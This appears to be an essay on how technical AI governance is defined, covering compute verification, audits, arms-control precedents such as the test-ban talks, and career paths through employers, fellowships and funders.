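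One of Kroll and colleagues' examples is an American algorithm that helped decide which patients should receive extra care. Its developers used a patient's health costs as a measure of illness. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure would cause it. Kroll and colleagues think that too much AI safety research consists of improving components or performing "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They count model-focused audits and documentation among these rituals. They would rather see senior safety staff, rewards for habitual critics and honest reviews after near misses.

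This is a convincing argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one against testing itself. The hospital case even supports testing to some extent, because Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in 2019 through a fairly ordinary technical assessment, comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health. But Kroll and colleagues do identify a real gap in the Open Problems map, which leaves out companies' internal processes as mostly non-technical. Before the Challenger launch, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's seals could fail in the cold. The organisation failed to act on what they knew, and a better test of the seals might not have changed that.

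*Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) presents the move from technical to sociotechnical alignment as a sign of maturity. It describes technical alignment as assuming that a system is safe if it does what its operator intends. That may be a fair criticism of some alignment research, but it hardly applies to technical AI governance. People want chip monitoring and outside audits largely because they don't trust every operator's intentions.

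Policymakers don't seem to think in sociotechnical terms. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the 18 reports that American state AI committees had published. The committees gave more attention to benefits than to risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and in isolation. The study uses academic researchers' concerns as its standard, and one of its authors, Katharina Reinecke, co-organised the CHI workshop. It is good evidence that the committees think differently from these researchers, but it can't show that following the researchers' advice would produce better laws.

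### Which harms count

Open Philanthropy limited its call to catastrophic risk. Reuel and colleagues set no such limit, and several of their problems concern more ordinary harms, such as copyright infringement, bias and environmental damage. Software can easily find exact copies of a protected text in a dataset, but deciding whether a partial match infringes copyright is harder because it depends on the law, the degree of similarity and how the developer will use the text. Outsiders who can't see the dataset have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour, and the methods for this are not yet robust. A dataset can also be biased as a whole even if no single item is objectionable, so deleting bad items won't always help. AI's environmental impact includes the water used to cool data centres and the mining of materials for chips, as well as electricity use.

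The main argument for the narrow focus is the scale of the possible harm. Open Philanthropy thought AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps within 15 years, and a funder who believes this will naturally put extinction risk ahead of copyright. Large publishers can also pay for their own detection tools, but hardly anyone has a commercial reason to develop ways of verifying a treaty.

Kroll and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They reject treating AI as a disaster in itself, and they reject questions about hypothetical future inventions, because they think both distract from how harm arises in real systems. They also endorse the complaint that people concerned with existential risk have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignore work from outside their circle. The complaint about narrowness has some force, given how few organisations fund this field. The objection to hypothetical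 inventions is less persuasive. Testing whether an existing model can help someone make a pathogen concerns a real system, and the disasters that Kroll and colleagues study were also rare events that people had dismissed as unlikely.

Whichever side is right about priorities, the type of harm is a poor way to define the field, because the same tool often helps address the harms that each side cares about. A method for detecting whether a model was trained on a particular text would work for both a novel and instructions for making a virus. Readings of a chip's power use, which Rahman and Tajdari used to detect hidden training, would also help an environmental regulator.

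### Neutrality and surveillance

Reuel and colleagues take no position on which policies are desirable. They point out that the aims behind their open problems can conflict, since wide access to a model makes it harder to keep secure. They don't expect anyone to adopt all the solutions together. They also warn that some tools are dual-use. For example, hardware that reveals who is training the largest models could also help a government spy on individuals who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

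MIRI advocates an international agreement to restrict AI training, and its governance team designs ways to verify one, so it is not neutral in this way. Individual papers can still be fairly neutral. MIRI says that Scher's study of how to verify limits on AI research contains no recommendations for specific restrictions. But in its summary of the study, MIRI also argues that governments must restrict such research if they want lasting control over what AI can do.

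Building a detector of hidden training changes the politics of AI regulation, even though the device works equally well for a treaty, a reporting law or a company's own accounts. Baker valued monitoring partly because it would make regulation easier to pass, so anyone who thinks such regulation is a mistake has a reason to oppose the detector too. Even Reuel and colleagues make one judgement about whether governance is worth helping, when they argue that progress on the problems they identify would make AI governance more robust on balance.

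Arms control offers a precedent for the worry about surveillance. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet reconnaissance aircraft could fly freely over each other's territory. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the plan as both a peace measure and an intelligence measure. American leaders feared a surprise attack, and the flights would have reassured them. But the United States also had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about where to aim them, which the flights would have supplied. The Soviet Union refused. A complete register of a rival's data centres would similarly provide both reassurance and targeting information.

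### The test-ban objection

A reader who replied to Baker's post agreed that technical work has often made arms control possible, but said that engineers had also held up a ban on nuclear tests by pursuing perfect monitoring. In the reader's account, the engineers went beyond what the governments needed, which let opponents claim that the treaty's guarantees weren't good enough.

The reader credited the argument to the historian Richard Dean Burns, but Burns's account in *Arms Control and Disarmament* is slightly different. It concerns the negotiations that began under Eisenhower in the late 1950s, long before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. The experts, who were seismologists and other specialists, needed to distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, and they found methods that most people involved accepted. They then kept trying to reduce an already low error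 rate, and critics argued that nobody could be completely certain of catching a cheat. The treaty of 1963 banned all tests except those underground, and the United States announced 683 more tests between 1964 and 1998.

Other accounts put more of the blame on the treaty's opponents. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article about later limits on testing with the same title as the SIPRI study, accuses them of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then calling these a fatal flaw. SIPRI describes a similar tactic in talks on missiles with several warheads. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspections if the Soviet side proposed a ban, although he must have known it would probably refuse them.

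Burns's own evidence suggests that better monitoring would not have been enough. In 1977 the Soviet Union was willing to accept automatic, tamper-proof seismic stations on its territory. Agreement seemed close, but the American weapons laboratories, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the energy secretary blocked it. The experts' perfectionism gave opponents a useful argument, but it probably wasn't the main reason a complete ban took so long.

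The objection is still a useful warning for people who design ways to verify AI agreements. Under certain assumptions, Cankaya's method of checking a data centre's records has a 96% chance of catching scattered false entries. That might be more than enough to deter a government from cheating, but an opponent of the agreement could describe the other 4% as a loophole. More engineering can shrink the gap but can't determine how small it needs to be. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) argues for deliberation in AI policymaking because purely technical methods are limited when people dispute what the problem is. How much risk of cheating to accept is a question of that kind. Averell Harriman, who negotiated the 1963 treaty, took scientists to Moscow as advisers but kept them off the negotiating team. He thought experts should point out the dangers and political leaders should decide whether the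 benefits outweighed them.

It is less clear whether the engineering should wait for the politics. A Soviet ambassador compared the test-ban talks to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. SIPRI has some sympathy for this, but notes the American answer that there is little point in shooting the bear if nobody can preserve the skin. MIRI's engineers are following the American approach by working on verification before any government has agreed to restrict AI training. They risk spending years perfecting methods for a treaty that never comes. But if they waited, governments that suddenly wanted a treaty might have no way to check compliance.

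### A second "TAIG"

The Open Problems paper abbreviates technical AI governance to "TAIG". TAIG 2026, the *International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance*, uses the same initials but is separate from the ICML workshops and has a different scope. It is scheduled for Hong Kong in late November 2026. Its topics include AI regulation and human oversight, but also ways to reduce bias in models and techniques for value alignment. The workshop therefore covers alignment training, the only item in the table that all three definitions exclude.

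## What the label means for people choosing work

Career advisers use the term more loosely than researchers do. 80,000 Hours advises people who want their work to do good. Its 2026 career review, *Technical governance*, covers generating policy ideas, assessing whether they are technically feasible, and implementing them once a government adopts them.

In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill to close a loophole that let companies use export-controlled chips remotely, through cloud services. The bill involves several kinds of work. Someone first had to notice that a company can rent a chip it isn't allowed to buy. Someone also has to work out whether a cloud provider can tell what its customers are running, and then build the checks. The Open Problems paper covers this engineering under classifying and verifying workloads. But 80,000 Hours also counts explaining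 the engineering to a senator's staff as part of the field, and several experts told the organisation that being a "bridge" between technical people and policymakers is one of the most useful skills in this career.

80,000 Hours warns that some technical AI governance jobs are less technical than they sound and consist largely of talking and writing about technology. People who want to build things may therefore want to read job descriptions carefully.

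### Who the employers are

80,000 Hours groups employers into five kinds:

- Third-party auditors test whether a model has dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it, as the nonprofit METR does. They may also check a company's use of computing power or its information security. 80,000 Hours expects this group to grow as more regulation takes effect.
- Think tanks study policy problems and brief officials, so the technical work is mostly analysis and explanation.
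- Other nonprofits include Epoch AI, which forecasts trends in AI, Palisade Research, which tests models for abilities such as hacking, and the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for safety laws.
- AI companies have their own staff for security, model evaluations and policies on scaling up models safely.
- Governments need people to write technical standards, run export controls and advise decision-makers. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology does the first of these and the Bureau of Industry and Security the second.

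The Open Problems paper's definition of technical AI governance covers METR's tests and Epoch's forecasts, but not the Secure AI Project's campaigning. Job titles aren't a reliable guide to the work. In July 2024 Lisa Soder was both a senior policy researcher and acting head of technical AI governance at interface. According to interface's *Mind the Gap* (2024), she gave a talk at ICML that month on how far the tools and technical staff available to governments fall short of their plans for AI. She drew her evidence from EU, US and Chinese policy documents. Analysing them takes technical knowledge, but it isn't engineering.

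### Are technical people really scarce?

80,000 Hours believes there are far more open jobs than people qualified to fill them. It also thinks the jobs require fewer qualifications than many people assume. Applicants need to be comfortable with numbers and able to follow machine-learning papers, but employers in Washington often value even a bachelor's degree in computer science. Research jobs are more demanding and require roughly the same skills as AI safety research.

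Think tanks and governments pay technical staff much less than AI companies do, and the gap widens with seniority. Jobs that depend on government funding, political appointments or short contracts are also less secure. Some American government jobs require citizenship, and many in defence and intelligence require a security clearance.

80,000 Hours gives no vacancy figures to support its claim of a shortage. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field, also describes its own biggest bottleneck as people rather than money. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, though both may well be right.

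Job advertisements are somewhat better evidence, because an employer has to pay the people it hires. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, which closed in May 2026, was part of a search for more than ten people to work on global catastrophic risks (GCR). One profile it sought was "a technical AI governance specialist" who could connect knowledge of AI with policymaking in Washington. Starting pay for grantmakers ranged from $151,800 to $319,500, depending mainly on seniority. But most of the jobs did not require deep technical expertise, so the search is weak evidence about whether engineers are in short supply.

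A reported shortage of technical skills doesn't mean that newcomers will easily find a first job. By one unpublished estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, and many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The low acceptance rates suggest that the field isn't short of beginners. The shortage is more likely to be of experienced people who can lead projects and supervise others. ERA, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, England, says only a handful of mentors and organisations work on its mission.

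### How many people work on it

No one has properly updated Baker's early figure of 8 to 15 full-time people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety grew from 300 full-time equivalent workers in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and non-technical AI safety from 100 to 500. It has no separate category for technical governance. It counts staff at 49 organisations and classes policy, governance and advocacy as non-technical work, so a chip engineer at a think tank would presumably count as non-technical.

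The fivefold growth in non-technical work may also be exaggerated. The same analysis fits a trend of about 30% a year, and at that rate 100 people would become only 220 after three years. Either growth after 2022 was well above that trend, or the earlier count missed many people.

Fellowship intakes give a rough sense of how the field has grown. ERA typically takes 8 to 12 people in its technical AI governance stream, about as many as Baker's expert thought were working in the whole field in 2022. The fellows stay for only ten weeks, so together they do about two years of full-time work, but recruiting that many at once for one programme is still a sign of growth.

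### From a background to a problem

For people who want to do the research, Reuel and colleagues provide a guide that matches seven backgrounds to the problem areas on their map: machine-learning theory, applied machine learning, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware engineering, software engineering, and mathematics and statistics. All seven are technical, so the guide has no entry for someone whose strength is explaining chips to legislators.

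A cryptographer can choose from 17 of the 38 problem areas, more than anyone except a machine-learning theorist. One of them is verifiable audits. After an auditor approves a model, customers can't see whether the company is still running it or has replaced it with a cheaper one. The company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights and attach a "zero-knowledge proof" to each answer, which would convince anyone that the answer came from those weights without revealing them. Such proofs have so far taken much more computation than running the model, so reducing that computation would be a useful project.

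A hardware engineer could work on tamper-resistant hardware, which the guide lists only for that background. Rahman and Tajdari's detector of hidden training depends on it. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in devices that erase the keys if someone breaks in. An engineer would have to make similar protection work for AI chips, which run hot and need maintenance. It would also have to withstand break-in attempts by the chips' owner, which might be a government.

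The guide directs applied machine-learning engineers to problems such as efficient evaluation. Thorough testing is expensive, and the obvious way to save money is to ask fewer questions. If a model can answer half of a 10,000-question test correctly, a random sample of 400 questions will usually give a score within five percentage points of that, at 4% of the cost. This may be good enough for a rough comparison of models, but not for deciding whether one has crossed a legal threshold. An engineer would look for a way to choose questions that gives a more precise score for the same money.

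The guide lists no suitable professional background for testing AI agents, verifying systems that keep changing, or mapping supply chains, although an applied machine-learning engineer would be an obvious candidate for testing agents.

### Advice for founders

Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, included a research organisation for technical AI governance in a personal list of ten projects he wanted to see in 2025. He recommended the Open Problems paper as a source of topics. But he called the term "pretty broad/vague" and thought the organisation should focus on a few complementary directions, at least at first. Its founders would spend the first months choosing those directions, talking to people already working on them and hiring a few researchers.

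This seems sensible, since a handful of researchers can't cover cryptography, chip design and statistics at once. Hazell also treats the field as narrower than the Open Problems map does. He listed as separate projects an organisation to track AI agents that misbehave in real use and a company that would build AI systems to audit AI developers, though both would probably fit somewhere on the map.

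He also suggested that the new organisation run a three-to-six-month fellowship for technical people, with a part-time option for those who already have jobs.

### Fellowships

Fellowships are a common way into the field. They pay people to do a research project for two or three months, usually with an experienced mentor. The table gives the most recent details for five of them.

| Fellowship | Place of technical governance | Dates | Stipend | Conditions |
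|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Summer 2027 | Spread over several tracks | Applications open 17 December 2026; runs 1 June to 20 August 2027 | $19,200, plus housing | Open to many backgrounds; covers visas if needed |
| ERA, Winter 2027 | A stream of its own | Closed 13 September 2026; runs 18 January to 26 March 2027 | £10,000 | Age 18 or over; normally in person; sponsors visas |
| MIRI, 2026 | The whole programme | Closed; eight weeks between February and August 2026 | $1,200 a week | Research or policy experience; no visa sponsorship |
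| GovAI, Washington, 2026 | One of GovAI's areas of expertise | Ran 8 June to 28 August 2026 | $21,000 | Right to work in the United States |
| IAPS, Spring 2027 | Technical guidelines are a possible project | Three months | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows | Interest in an AI policy career |

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists technical governance as one of its specialities in *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. It also has a programme in Washington, described in *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. At the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), fellows' work may include drafting briefings, organising meetings or reviewing bills, according to *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

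ERA uses the label most explicitly. Its *About the Fellowship* describes separate streams for technical safety, governance and technical AI governance. The third stream covers compute governance, auditing, monitoring, verification through hardware, and technical standards. But ERA puts tests for dangerous capabilities in the technical safety stream, even though all three main definitions count them as technical governance. Someone who wants to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon should probably apply to ERA's technical safety stream.

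MIRI uses the label for almost the opposite mixture. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) suggested eight projects for fellows of its Technical Governance Team. Four are largely technical, such as detecting hidden training or limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. The other four are political or legal, and include analysing the American president's powers to halt AI development and studying how earlier treaties built trust between rivals. One of the programme's main aims was to find full-time staff for the team, so a lawyer could have been hired to work in technical governance.

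MATS, a larger fellowship in Berkeley and London, has dropped the label. A job listing, *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, still named technical governance as a research track, but the current seven tracks are empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. MATS's *Summer 2026* listed 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that programme across all subjects, so the number working on technical governance is again unknown.

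The work itself continues. For autumn 2026, MATS offered the same project group on verifying how people use AI chips in both its *Policy and Governance* and *Systems Security* tracks. The mentor, who signs as Mauricio and works in Washington, is presumably Baker. He asked applicants to both tracks for the same things, mainly good analysis, writing and judgement. But MATS welcomed economists, lawyers, historians and journalists as well as computer scientists to the policy track, while it wanted security applicants to have real depth in a field such as cryptography, chip security or low-level software. A lawyer interested in verification would have had a much better chance through the policy track.

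The track can also change the admissions process. In MATS's application round for winter 2027, applicants who passed the first stage of the empirical track had to take one or two standard assessments, and the coding test lasted three to five hours. Applicants to the other tracks went straight to choosing mentors, though a mentor could still set a test. Applicants may enter several tracks, so if a project fits two, it usually makes sense to apply to both.

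### Funding and publication

At Coefficient Giving, the label affects which staff consider a project. The governance team funds technical governance, which Coefficient Giving says includes evaluations and verification mechanisms. It also handles information security, including the protection of model weights. A separate team funds technical safety research. The two teams had similar budgets in 2025, when the governance team directed more than $140 million and the safety team expected to spend more than $130 million.

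But the reviewers are likely to have different strengths. Coefficient Giving wants its governance grantmakers to understand governments, AI companies and the politics within them, and considers knowledge of machine learning or hardware useful but not essential. A proposal for a chip monitor should therefore explain who would use the readings and what rule they would help to enforce. A technically strong proposal that left this out might do better with the safety team, though it might not fit there either.

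Applicants now have less choice about which label to apply under, because the governance call has closed and Project Tailwind invites founders under the single heading of AI safety. They can still decide how to describe their work, and naming both the technical problem and the intended user should help whichever team reads the description.

The label matters less for publication. The ICML workshops welcome papers on technical AI governance, but a paper on tamper-resistant chips could also go to a hardware or security conference, where more reviewers would know how to attack the design. Reuel and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a general machine-learning journal. Few legislators read that journal, so it makes sense to attach a two-page brief for policymakers, as they did.
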